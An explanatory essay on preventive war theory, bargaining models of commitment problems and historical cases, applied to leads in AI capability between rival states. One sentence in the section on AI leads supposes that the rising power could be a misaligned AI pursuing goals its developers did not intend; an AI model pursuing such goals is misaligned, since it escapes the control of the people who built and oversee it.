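# Preventive war, closing windows of opportunity, and leads in AI capability

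## What preventive war is, and why AI leads raise the question

A preventive war is one that a state begins now because it expects to be weaker relative to a rival later. Thucydides traced the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BCE to the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta, and historians have found similar reasoning behind many wars since. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently taken up the idea. Developers in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable systems, which may bring military power, and whoever is ahead today may not stay ahead for long. A state in that position looks at least a little like the declining powers of the past, though how closely it resembles them depends on what preventive war requires.

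### Prevention and preemption

The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, defines preventive war as the use of military force to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power between two states. The reasoning is "better now than later". Even if a declining state doesn't expect its rival to invade, it may fear that the rival will demand more as it grows and that its own threats will become less effective. Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, similarly calls a war preventive if the attacker wants to avoid a later war on worse terms or bargaining from weakness.

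Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 is a fairly clear example of preventive war. Russia was completing the Trans-Siberian railway, enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur. The Japanese general staff advised war, arguing that such a good opportunity would never come again. This argument rested on Russia's future strength, and would have held even if Russia had not been preparing to attack.

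In a preemptive attack, by contrast, a state strikes because it thinks the enemy is about to strike. In June 1967 Israeli officials feared an imminent Arab attack and believed that the side that moved first would gain a great deal. Moving first did help Israel greatly. On the first day of the war it destroyed 254 of Egypt's 385 combat aircraft and lost 19 of its own 197.

Many scholars distinguish preemption from prevention by timing, with preemption forestalling an attack expected within days and prevention one expected within years. Van Evera objects that this leaves the motive unclear, and that the remedy depends on the motive. When moving first brings an advantage, both sides have a reason to attack, and better warning systems reassure both. When power is shifting, only the declining side wants an early war, and no warning system will help because that side fears the shift itself. Levy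 adds that a preemptor would rather avoid war but sees no choice, whereas a preventer wants war in the short term, even if it would like the other side to be blamed for starting it. German leaders in 1914, for example, wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first.

Actual wars mix motives. The 1967 war had a preventive motive too, since Arab armies were gathering on Israel's borders and Israeli officers estimated that each day of waiting would mean another two hundred casualties. For this reason Levy advises treating prevention as a motive or a strategy, not as a type of war. The label "preventive war" mixes a cause with its effect and leaves unclear how strong the motive must be for a war to qualify. Levy knows of no case in which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself. When Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, it feared the arms Egypt was getting from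 Czechoslovakia, but it also had a rare chance to fight alongside Britain and France. Levy still uses the term as shorthand for a war in which the preventive motive is the main cause.

Treating prevention as a motive also helps because a motive can be stronger or weaker. Levy's earlier paper, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, made its strength depend on what a government expects: how fast it will decline, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely the government is to win.

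Two details of Levy's account matter for AI. First, the rival does not have to overtake anyone. A limited shift in power can be enough if it would carry the rival across an important threshold, such as getting nuclear weapons, which Israel tried to prevent by bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981. A technological breakthrough can cause such a shift, and so can a growing army. Second, the definition covers only military force. A government that secretly sabotages a rival's laboratories, builds up its own arsenal or looks for allies may have the same aim, but Levy counts these as alternatives to preventive war.

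### Windows of opportunity and vulnerability

A period of temporary advantage or weakness is usually called a window. Van Evera dates the usage to the 1970s and applies the term to any period when a state's relative strength is declining or about to decline. A window of opportunity is a fading chance to act from strength, while a window of vulnerability is a growing exposure to someone else's strength. A state that expects to fall from dominance to helplessness faces both at once.

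A window of opportunity for one state is usually a window of vulnerability for its rival. In 1914 Russia had a large armaments programme that would not be complete until 1917. General Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, argued that Germany would never again have such good odds. Russian generals knew that their country was vulnerable until the programme was finished. General Nicholas Janushkevich later explained that Russia had mobilized early partly because its leaders believed Germany was longing for war before then. So a window can also make the rising state nervous enough to act early, even though it would do better to wait.

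The match is not perfect, because governments see windows that don't exist. In the 1970s, many Americans feared that Soviet intercontinental missiles were opening a window of vulnerability for the United States. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the United States had seriously overestimated what those missiles could do, and the window never existed. Van Evera thinks windows have existed far more often in leaders' minds than in reality. A false window is just as dangerous as a real one, because a government that believes in it will act as though it were real.

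The size of a real window depends on how large an advantage an attacker needs, as well as on the size of the shift. Suppose a state has twice its rival's forces today and expects to have half as many as its rival in five years. If an attacker can conquer a defender with less than a two-to-one advantage, the window is enormous, because the state can conquer its rival now and its rival can conquer it later. But if an attacker needs three to one, neither side can conquer the other now or in five years, so by Van Evera's reasoning there is no window, even though the balance of forces reverses. The same test applies to AI, where a large gap on some measure of capability may or may not let one side do anything decisive to the other.

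Windows also differ in length. Some open slowly, through unequal economic growth or a long military buildup, while others last only weeks, as when one army mobilizes faster than another. An AI lead resembles both, because it rests on years of investment but may be only months long.

### Who starts the war

Scholars disagree about whether declining or rising states start wars, even though a window gives the declining state a reason to fight early and the rising state a reason to wait. In power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958 and developed with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980), the rising challenger attacks. The dominant state has built an international order that suits it. A challenger that grows strong enough fights to change that order, but only if it is unhappy with its place in it.

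The theory's proponents have disagreed about when the challenger attacks. Levy reviews the disagreement in *Roundtable XII-2*, by DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020). Organski at first held that the challenger attacks before it overtakes the dominant state. Organski and Kugler looked at more cases and concluded that it attacks afterwards. By 2000, other researchers in the same tradition were reporting that war becomes more likely before the overtaking and less likely after it.

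Levy's objection to the early version is that a challenger that attacks while still weaker will probably lose, and can improve its odds by waiting. Organski granted that such an attack would be "foolish". The dominant state can work this out too, which gives it a reason to strike while it is still ahead. This is preventive war theory, in which the declining state starts the war.

Power transition theorists reply that a dominant state that launched a preventive war would break its own rules and might drive away its allies. Levy does not find this persuasive, and it does seem weak. Allies who like the existing order have more to fear from a new power that would replace it than from one breach of its norms. Levy also suspects that the material damage from a war with a nuclear-armed rival would deter a dominant state far more than the diplomatic damage.

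This does not settle the matter in favour of preventive war theory. Levy treats the two as alternative routes from a power shift to a war, and thinks scholars on both sides have paid too little attention to who attacked whom, and when. There may be other routes. Steve Chan, whose book on the rivalry between the United States and China the roundtable discussed, points to emotions such as fear, resentment and desperation, which might explain why some declining states take wild risks and some rising ones attack too soon.

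Applied to AI, power transition theory implies that the danger comes from a dissatisfied follower as it catches up with the leader, while preventive war theory implies that it comes from a leader that expects to lose its lead.

### Leads in AI

An AI lead is how far the developer or state with the most capable AI is ahead of the next, in capability or in months. The side ahead is the leader, and the side catching up is the follower. How well anyone can measure the lead is a separate problem.

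The most advanced AI developers are currently companies, but states fight most wars. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think this difference matters less than it seems to. Governments can buy what companies make, and the US government has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, to obtain AI for military uses. Foreign governments may also assume that companies have closer ties to their home governments than they do. When Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

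Much of the worry is about systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers think that a state with sole possession of such a system would gain a decisive strategic advantage, or enough superiority to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and to keep doing so. Patell and Guest doubt this is possible, because the state would have to be confident that any retaliation, even nuclear, would not do it disastrous harm, and several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. They add that rival governments might fear such an advantage anyway, which again raises the problem of false windows.

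The rising power might also be a misaligned AI rather than another country, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

A leader in AI who expects the follower to catch up may feel pressure to use its lead before losing it. That pressure may be stronger if the leader believes in a decisive strategic advantage, which by definition does not run out, because it may then be tempted to turn a temporary lead into a permanent one while it still can. But a small early lead might also compound into a large one, because better AI helps to build better AI. A leader who expects this has no closing window to worry about. The follower does, and may consider striking first. Patell and Guest discuss this version of the problem, in which American progress alarms other states enough to tempt them into preventive conflict. The writers they cite disagree widely about how likely such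 a conflict is.

### Three ways to use a lead

People can mean quite different things by "using" an AI lead. One is attacking the rival's AI programme, for instance by bombing the data centres where it trains its systems. This is prevention in Levy's sense, and the 1981 strike on the Iraqi reactor is a close historical parallel. As Levy says of any state considering such a strike, the attacker would have to ask how the target would respond, whether the strike would really set the programme back, and how soon the target could rebuild.

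With coercion, by contrast, the leader threatens the follower while its threats are still effective, perhaps to make the follower stop training more capable systems or to settle an unrelated dispute on favourable terms. American policy in the early 1950s, as Van Evera describes it, is an example. From 1952 the United States had a growing military advantage over the Soviet Union that its government expected to fade. It did not start a war, but it became markedly tougher from Berlin to Indochina, and it planned to fight a general war if Berlin came under attack. A leader that uses coercion may not want a war, but it can still end up in one if the other side refuses to back down.

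A leader can also use its lead to improve safety. If a developer is six months ahead and the follower's pace does not change, the developer can hold back its newest system for up to six months, test it for dangerous behaviour and fix what it finds, without falling behind. This harms nobody, but each month of testing shortens the lead by a month. As with an attack, the opportunity ends once the follower draws level, so the pressure to use a lead before it disappears can be an argument for caution.

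Doing all three at once is hard. Patell and Guest warn that governments that feel threatened by American AI might develop and deploy their own more recklessly to keep up. A leader that starts by making threats may cause its rival to speed up, and so lose some of the months it could have spent on testing.

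## Why a declining state may fight although war is costly

A state that expects to grow weaker has a reason to prefer war now to war later, but this does not explain why it would fight at all. Both governments know beforehand that war is expensive. They should be able to estimate the likely outcome, agree to something close to it, and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), called this the central puzzle about war and complained that most accounts of preventive war ignore it. These accounts explain why the declining state is afraid, but not why the rising state, which wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, doesn't offer enough concessions to prevent one.

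In Fearon's illustration, two players divide $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player on average, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both. More generally, suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and the war would cost them cA and cB respectively, as shares of the prize. Both then prefer peace to war if A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

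These costs are measured relative to what is at stake. Two states with little to gain from beating each other face high costs in this sense, even if the fighting would do little damage. A government that thinks it could gain an enormous amount may consider the costs of even a terrible war small.

The result needs a few assumptions, which Fearon considers weak. The states must recognise that there is a true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. They must not enjoy gambling for its own sake. And they must be able to divide the prize. Even when that seems difficult, as in a dispute over who inherits a throne, states can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another, or take turns. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts among families.

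Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might still fail to reach a bargain. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a motive to bluff. The second is a commitment problem. Both sides can see a good bargain, but one of them would later have a reason to break it, and nobody could force it to comply. Fearon classes preventive war as a commitment problem.

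Better intelligence can help a state detect bluffs, but it can't stop the other side from breaking a promise once it has good reason to. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), adds that some wars begin after uncertainty has shrunk. Britain spent much of the 1930s unsure how much Hitler wanted, and went to war once it was fairly confident that it could not accept his aims.

### The promise a rising state cannot keep

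Suppose the rising state promises that if the declining state doesn't attack, the declining state will go on receiving the share it could win today, even after it has been overtaken. Both sides would prefer this to war. But once the rising state is stronger, it will have a reason to demand better terms, and the declining state will accept them because a war would by then leave it worse off. Both governments can foresee this. In Fearon's account, the problem arises even if neither state misjudges the other and the rising state isn't especially greedy.

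A declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect the rising state to invade, since an invasion would be costly for the rising state too. In Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later. Austrian leaders in 1914, for example, had reason to fear that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans, whether or not it ever attacked them. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in exchange for being left alone, but Fearon thinks nobody could have enforced such a promise and that it was hardly worth proposing.

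The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, the rising state would gain no leverage from its growth, and the declining state would not need to fight now. But the rising state knows that the declining state will prefer to concede at that point.

The rising state may be able to avert war by handing over some of the sources of its new strength, so that the declining state no longer has to rely on a promise of restraint. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" as an example. States that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains, which gave the others less reason to attack.

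A declining state may become harder to deal with even if it does not attack. Van Evera argues that some declining states rush their diplomacy to settle disputes while they are still strong, and make mistakes as a result. Others give up on negotiation because they expect the rising state to break any agreement, and their disputes get worse.

### A model with two periods

A simple model shows how large the problem has to be before it causes a war. States A and B divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. A is in decline, so it would win a war today with probability pH and a war tomorrow with a lower probability, pL. The winner of a war today takes both prizes. A war in either period imposes a cost of cA on A and cB on B.

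If A attacks today, it can expect to win 2pH, less its costs, which comes to 2pH − cA.

If A waits, B can hand over the whole of today's prize, worth 1, but no more than that. Tomorrow B could fight and expect 1 − pL − cB, so it will never settle for less. That leaves at most pL + cB for A. Peace is therefore worth no more than 1 + pL + cB to A, even if B is as generous as it can credibly be. A attacks if war is worth more than this, which after rearranging gives:

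2pH − pL − (cA + cB) > 1

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1 today and 1 tomorrow. A has a 0.9 chance of winning a war today but only a 0.3 chance tomorrow, and war costs each side 0.1. Attacking today is worth 1.7 to A, because victory would secure the prize in both periods (2 × 0.9 − 0.1). The best available peace is worth only 1.4 to A. B can give A the whole prize today, but tomorrow B would rather fight than give A more than 0.4. A therefore attacks today.

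This war is wasteful even from A's point of view. It leaves B with an expected 0.1, so a peaceful division that gave A 1.75 and B 0.25 would be better for both. But A can collect only 1 of its 1.75 today. B would have to hand over the other 0.75 tomorrow and keep 0.25, even though by then it could expect 0.6 from fighting. B would break the agreement, so A does not accept it.

Changing one assumption at a time shows what the war depends on. The last row instead changes both probabilities, to describe a state that is declining steeply but isn't confident of winning now.

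| | pH | pL | Total costs | Left side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong now, steep decline | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.3 | War |
| Mild decline | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Peace is possible |
| Costlier war | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Peace is possible |
| Doubtful victory now | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Peace is possible |

The last row is perhaps surprising, because A's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and it still has no need to fight. A war today would be worth 1.1 to A, and B has plenty to offer instead, because a state with a 0.4 chance of winning gives up a lot when it surrenders all of today's prize. When pH is 0.9, A could already expect to win nearly everything by fighting, so B has little more to offer. At total costs of 0.2, A has to fight only if its present chance of winning is above 0.6, no matter how low that chance will be tomorrow. If total costs reach 1, which is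 half of everything at stake, no combination of odds satisfies the inequality.

The inequality shows only whether peace is possible, because it assumes that tomorrow B will concede as much as it would to avoid war. In Fearon's own model, the rising state instead sets the terms and leaves the declining state just enough to stop it from fighting. In the two-period version, A would then get only pL − cA tomorrow. A therefore loses cA whether it fights today or accepts B's terms tomorrow, so its costs cancel out and it attacks whenever 2pH − pL is greater than 1. With the costs shared equally, all four rows of the table end in war. Above the inequality's threshold, no credible offer can prevent war. Below it, whether A attacks depends a lot on how hard it expects B to bargain once B is stronger.

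The model also has only two periods, so today counts for half of the total. If a third period is added in which A is still weak, and the costs stay the same, the condition for war becomes 3pH − 2pL − (cA + cB) > 1. The three peaceful rows now give 1.1, 1.5 and 1.4, so all three end in war. B can still hand over only one period's prize before the balance changes, while A stands to lose in two. A short period of strength followed by a long period of weakness is therefore more dangerous than in the two-period table, and A's doubtful odds of winning today are less likely to prevent war.

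### What Powell added

By 2006, "commitment problem" risked becoming a label for any war that rational states could not avoid by bargaining. Powell found that the different versions of the problem shared a condition for war. Each side can secure a certain amount by fighting and will reject any deal that gives it less. The bargaining surplus is whatever is left after each has received its amount. War follows if the amount the rising state can secure grows by more than the surplus from one period to the next.

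The two-period inequality is a special case of this. In the first row of the table, B can secure 0.1 by fighting today and 0.6 by fighting tomorrow. This increase of 0.5 exceeds the surplus of 0.2 that war would destroy.

Powell also worked out the case where the rivalry never ends and both states care about the future almost as much as about today. Let d be the share of the prize that fighting destroys, and Δ the one-time drop in the declining state's chance of winning. The declining state fights if Δ(1 − d) > d. The drop must exceed about 0.11 if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and 0.25 if it would destroy a fifth. If war would destroy half, no drop is large enough. The current odds of winning don't appear in this condition because anything the rival can hand over before the shift is worth very little compared with an endless future.

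The same reasoning covers preemptive attack. A state that bargains instead of striking gives its opponent the chance to strike first. If striking first brings a large advantage, the decision to bargain causes a large and sudden shift in power toward the opponent.

The commitment problem can also arise when states bargain over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights. A concession today weakens the state that makes it and invites further demands. Fearon had found that this leads to war only if the concession causes a sudden jump in power, because otherwise the two sides can settle through a series of small concessions. Powell showed that if war destroys a fixed share of the prize, a small jump is not enough to cause war. A government asked to give up advanced AI chips for the sake of peace might face a similar problem if the chips added enough to its power.

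Powell also describes a cause of war that doesn't depend on shifting power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state that expects to pay for this indefinitely may decide that a single war to remove the threat would be cheaper.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that none of these versions explains how fighting solves the commitment problem. If B cannot be trusted because it will be stronger tomorrow, a war helps A only if it stops B from becoming stronger. The two-period model assumes that it does, by letting a war today decide the outcome in both periods. A war that left B free to recover would be worth much less to A.

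Experiments give the basic idea some support. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, had people play a two-stage bargaining game resembling the model. In each stage, the rising side made an offer and the declining side either accepted it or fought. The odds shifted towards the rising side between stages. As the theory implies, players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller and when the rising side could commit. High fighting costs almost eliminated the wars in some conditions. Wars also became less likely when players could talk to each other or played repeatedly, although talk should make no difference in the basic model because it binds no one. People in a laboratory apparently trust each other somewhat more than the states in the model do, but it's hard to know whether governments would.

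### Levy's variables and Copeland's theory

Levy had approached the question historically in 1987, with the four expectations that strengthen or weaken the preventive motive. Three of them have counterparts in the model. The probability of winning now at an acceptable cost corresponds to pH and the costs of war, the state's future inferiority to pL, and the rate of decline to the size and timing of the drop from one period to the next. Levy later added that governments often can't tell how far a rival will rise, and use the speed of its rise as a clue. A fast decline also leaves them less time to rearm, find allies or reach an accommodation.

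The model omits the fourth variable, the probability of a later war. In it, no one fights later, and A just accepts worse terms once it is weaker. Levy includes both the fear of worse terms and the fear of a later war. This seems right as a description of how governments think, because a leader who believes that war is coming anyway can prefer to fight early without reasoning about future bargaining.

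Levy also gives weight to the declining state's beliefs about its rival's intentions. In the model, B always exploits its strength. Suppose instead that the balance of power is the same as in the first row of the table, but A trusts B to leave it 0.8 of tomorrow's prize. Peace would then be worth up to 1.8 to A and war 1.7, so A would have no reason to attack.

Some of Levy's other influences affect the terms of the model. Allies and economic revival can raise pL, although Levy suspects that great powers hesitate to rely on allies for long-term security because alliances tend not to last. Elected leaders may give the future less weight, since they would suffer politically for a war now and could leave the consequences of decline to their successors. pH depends partly on military plans. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee 2006) compares twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860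 and 1945. It argues that war is likely if the declining state plans to win by manoeuvre, but that the shift will pass peacefully if it plans a war of attrition. A state that expects to wear down its enemy has less hope of a quick victory with few losses.

Attitudes to risk are harder to fit into the model. Levy cites experiments in which people chose a certain gain over a gamble worth 20 to 30 per cent more on average, but gambled to avoid a certain loss even when they could expect to lose more by it. If governments behave similarly, a declining state might attack at odds too poor to justify war in the model, while a rising state should be content to wait. This may help explain Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, which Levy treats as an important exception to the rule that weaker states rarely start preventive wars.

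The political scientist Dale Copeland combined several of these ideas in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). His "dynamic differentials" theory holds that the most dangerous states are those still militarily strong but expecting a deep decline. Weak states have little hope of winning, and strong states that expect to stay strong have no reason to take the risk. The danger is greatest when a state has the best armed forces but a smaller economy and fewer resources than its rival, because it has little hope of regaining its position once it declines.

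This fits the inequality well. The left side is largest when pH is high and pL is low, and pH counts double because a victory today settles both periods. Levy had made the related point that a state with an enormous advantage over a weak but growing opponent faces no immediate threat and has less reason to act. In the model, such a state might have a pH of 1 and a pL of 0.9, so with total costs of 0.2 the left side is only 0.9.

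Copeland also expects a power shift to be more dangerous when two states are far more powerful than the rest. As Levy summarises the argument, a declining state among several great powers has a better chance of finding allies against its rival, and it has to worry that a war would leave it exposed to the others. Competition between the United States and China in advanced AI looks closer to the two-state case, at least if no third country is near the front.

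### What an AI case would have to supply

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two explanations to a race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one state succeeds, mainly because of the commitment problem. A state on the verge of superintelligence plausibly could not make convincing promises about how it would use the technology. But the inability to commit is only one part of the inequality, so judging the risk of war also requires estimating the other terms.

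The first is pH, the chance that an attack would succeed now. A leader in AI has a high pH only if its lead or its existing forces would let it defeat the follower or wreck the follower's AI programme. If the leader is pulling away, the follower is the declining state, and pH is the follower's chance of attacking successfully before the gap grows.

Choosing a value for pL requires estimating how much worse the declining state's position would become. If the follower only draws level, the former leader might have even odds, or a pL of 0.5. With pH at 0.9 and total costs at 0.2, this gives 1.1, which still means war, but total costs of 0.3 or more would make peace possible. If the other side's AI would give it a decisive strategic advantage, pL would be close to zero. The result therefore depends heavily on whether such an advantage is possible, or whether governments think it is.

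That belief also affects the costs, which the model measures relative to the prize. Nuclear retaliation could easily push them above 1, where no odds justify an attack. But a government that expects superintelligence to determine the future of the world might accept losses that it would refuse in an ordinary dispute. Someone arguing that AI will cause a preventive war has to show that the stakes grow faster than the damage, which is difficult when the states have nuclear weapons.

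Time matters more in the AI case than a model with two equal periods suggests. If a lead lasts six months and its loss would matter for decades, the rising state has only six months to make concessions while it is still weaker. It would also need something worth conceding. It might agree to pause its most advanced training, but a pause removes the threat only while it lasts, and the state might continue training in secret.

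Finally, the model assumes that the attacker incurs cA once and receives both prizes if it wins, so an attack would have to settle the future as well as the present. But a state that lost a data centre would still have its engineers' knowledge. If it rebuilt within a year or two, it would be back on the same path with a stronger reason for hostility, and the attacker would have incurred cA only for a delay.

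## How often states with closing windows have attacked

Van Evera thinks nine major wars since 1756 arguably arose from windows or from false beliefs about them. By broader counts, preventive and preemptive wars together make up between a fifth and a third of the major wars since 1816. These figures leave out the times a state watched its advantage shrink and stayed at peace, which one would also need to count to know how often closing windows lead to war. Those cases are easy to miss because historians write less about them than about wars.

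In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), written during the American alarm over Soviet missiles, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argued that states usually do not attack when they have such a chance. In his view, leaders start wars mainly because they feel they must, to escape a threat to their country's position or their own, and a favourable military balance does little to tempt leaders who feel no such need.

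German behaviour before the First World War fits this well. In 1905 Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, so it could hardly have helped its ally France. Germany kept the peace despite this excellent opportunity, then went to war nine years later, when its odds were worse. This suggests that a temporary advantage is much less dangerous if its holder isn't afraid of what comes afterwards. It doesn't refute preventive war theory, since fear of decline is a need in Lebow's sense.

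### Germany and Russian rearmament, 1914

According to Levy, German generals were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that, because of Russia's armaments programme, they might lose to Russia and France together by 1917. They planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then move the army east, which would work only while Russia was slow to mobilise. New railways would speed up Russian mobilisation, so a fairly modest increase in Russian strength could ruin the plan.

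The evidence for this shift was good, because Russia could hardly hide new railways or a larger army. When a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne at Sarajevo in June 1914, Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia even if Russia intervened. By early August Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

Germany defeated Russia, the rival it had feared. Russia collapsed in 1917, the year its military programme was due to finish, and accepted a harsh peace in March 1918. Eight months later Germany lost the war to a coalition that by then included the United States.

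Historians still disagree about whether prevention was the main cause of the First World War. Levy cites the German historian Fritz Fischer for the claim that German leaders wanted to block Russia's rise, but Fischer argued that they also wanted to dominate Europe. His best-known evidence is a list of war aims from September 1914, which included annexations and a German-led economic bloc. Critics reply that the list dates from after the war began, when victory looked close, so the aims on it may not be the reasons German leaders went to war.

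Van Evera puts more weight on a mistaken belief that conquest was easy, and uses the outbreak of this war as the main test of that idea. His explanation only partly conflicts with the preventive one. If German generals had foreseen four years of trench warfare, Russia's growth might have worried them just as much, but an early war would not have looked like a solution.

It is also unclear whether war would have come without the assassination. Lebow (2009) notes that until recently, most historians thought some other provocation would have set off a continental war. If they were wrong, Germany might have remained at peace through 1917, and scholars would now count it among the declining powers that did not attack.

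Prevention seems to explain Germany's decision in July 1914 better than it explains the crisis itself. It gives a reason why German leaders risked a general war when they could have held Austria back. But they faced that choice only because of the assassination of Franz Ferdinand and Austria's quarrel with Serbia.

### Japan and the oil embargo, 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina in July 1941, the American government froze Japan's assets, which soon cut off the oil. Japan's reserves would last less than two years. The United States was also expanding its fleet, and Japanese naval planners estimated that their navy would fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941 to 30 per cent by 1944.

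Few governments have had clearer evidence of decline than Japan's. Its officials could measure the country's oil stocks, and the US Congress had openly voted for the new ships. Copeland, writing in the same collection as Levy, traces the fear of decline further back, to trade restrictions that followed the Depression and threatened Japan's access to raw materials.

The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China as well as Indochina, but Japanese leaders refused. In December 1941 they attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. They hoped to win quickly, fortify what they had taken and wait for the Americans to tire of fighting and negotiate. Japan surrendered in 1945, after about three million Japanese had died.

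This case is the hardest to fit into the bargaining model, because Japan attacked despite a poor chance of winning. The tendency to gamble when facing a certain loss probably explains part of the decision, but the terms Japan could get without a war also mattered. Unlike the rising state in the model, the United States conceded very little, partly because many of its officials did not believe Japan would dare to attack. Dean Acheson, who helped run the embargo at the State Department, thought no rational Japanese leader could expect anything but disaster from a war.

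American officials meant the embargo to restrain Japan, but it also gave Japanese leaders a deadline, because every month of waiting used up oil the navy would need if it fought.

### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States came out of the Second World War as the only country with atomic bombs. Its leaders knew they would lose this monopoly, but not when. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

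Some Americans wanted to act first. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them. President Truman's administration instead proposed international control of atomic energy that year. After the Soviet Union rejected the proposal, the administration relied on economic aid to Europe, a larger arsenal and, from 1949, the NATO alliance. When the secretary of the navy publicly suggested in 1950 that the United States might start a war to secure peace, Truman replied that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

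Moral objections mattered, but an attack also had poor prospects. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and about fifty in mid-1948. In 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on seventy Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent and would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could still have advanced into Western Europe. Van Evera's test measures an advantage by what it would allow its holder to do. By that test, the window was much smaller than the word "monopoly" implies.

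Public opinion was another obstacle. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Levy quotes, thought that Americans would support "really bold action only in response to great anger or great fright". A rise in an enemy's capability would not frighten them enough. But Levy cites work suggesting that American attitudes to preventive war have changed over time, so Brodie's observation may not hold for every generation.

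The Soviet Union got the bomb, but it and the United States never fought the general war that some Americans had wanted to fight sooner. This doesn't prove that waiting was safe, because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have ended in war. But people who argue for an early war often assume that a later and worse one is nearly certain, and in this case it wasn't.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

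Nuclear programmes are the closest thing to a repeated test of the theory. They cause a sudden shift in power, they take years to complete, and outsiders can often see at least part of the work. A rival government can also attack the programme itself without trying to defeat the whole country.

Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most of them took place during wars that had started for other reasons, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in Norway and the Iraqi raids on Iran's Bushehr power plant in the 1980s. According to Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, only two had come in peacetime by then, both by Israel. Governments had considered many more:

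| Government | Target | When | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Early 1960s | Officials thought the military costs too high |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | The United States did not agree to help |
| India | Pakistan | 1980s | Partly a fear of international condemnation |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | Expected military costs, then a diplomatic deal |
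| United States | Syria | 2007 | Expected political costs; Israel attacked instead |

In some of these cases, the state came close to attacking. President Kennedy's options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs, and the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike before calling it off at the last minute. Of the five targets, all but Syria went on to build nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war.

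**Osirak, 1981.** Iraq had bought a 70-megawatt research reactor from France, and Saddam Hussein had publicly called the purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. In 1979 Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant that damaged the reactor cores. In June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before it had started operating.

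The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak later said the Israeli raid on the Osiraq reactor had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, thinks it caused no substantial delay. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms of plutonium. Israel estimated the reactor could make 8 kilograms a year, France estimated 4, Iraq 2 and the CIA 1. The US Congressional Research Service thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make enough for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

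Evasion would have been difficult too. Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times while French technicians worked on the site. It would also have used more fuel than normal research required, and France supplied the fuel. Reiter expects that France would have noticed and cut off the supply.

The raid may even have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. After it, Saddam Hussein put more resources into the nuclear programme and hid it. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* reports that the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found the raid made Iraq much more determined to get a nuclear weapon. Iraq's secret enrichment programme grew through the 1980s, and inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War were surprised by how advanced it was.

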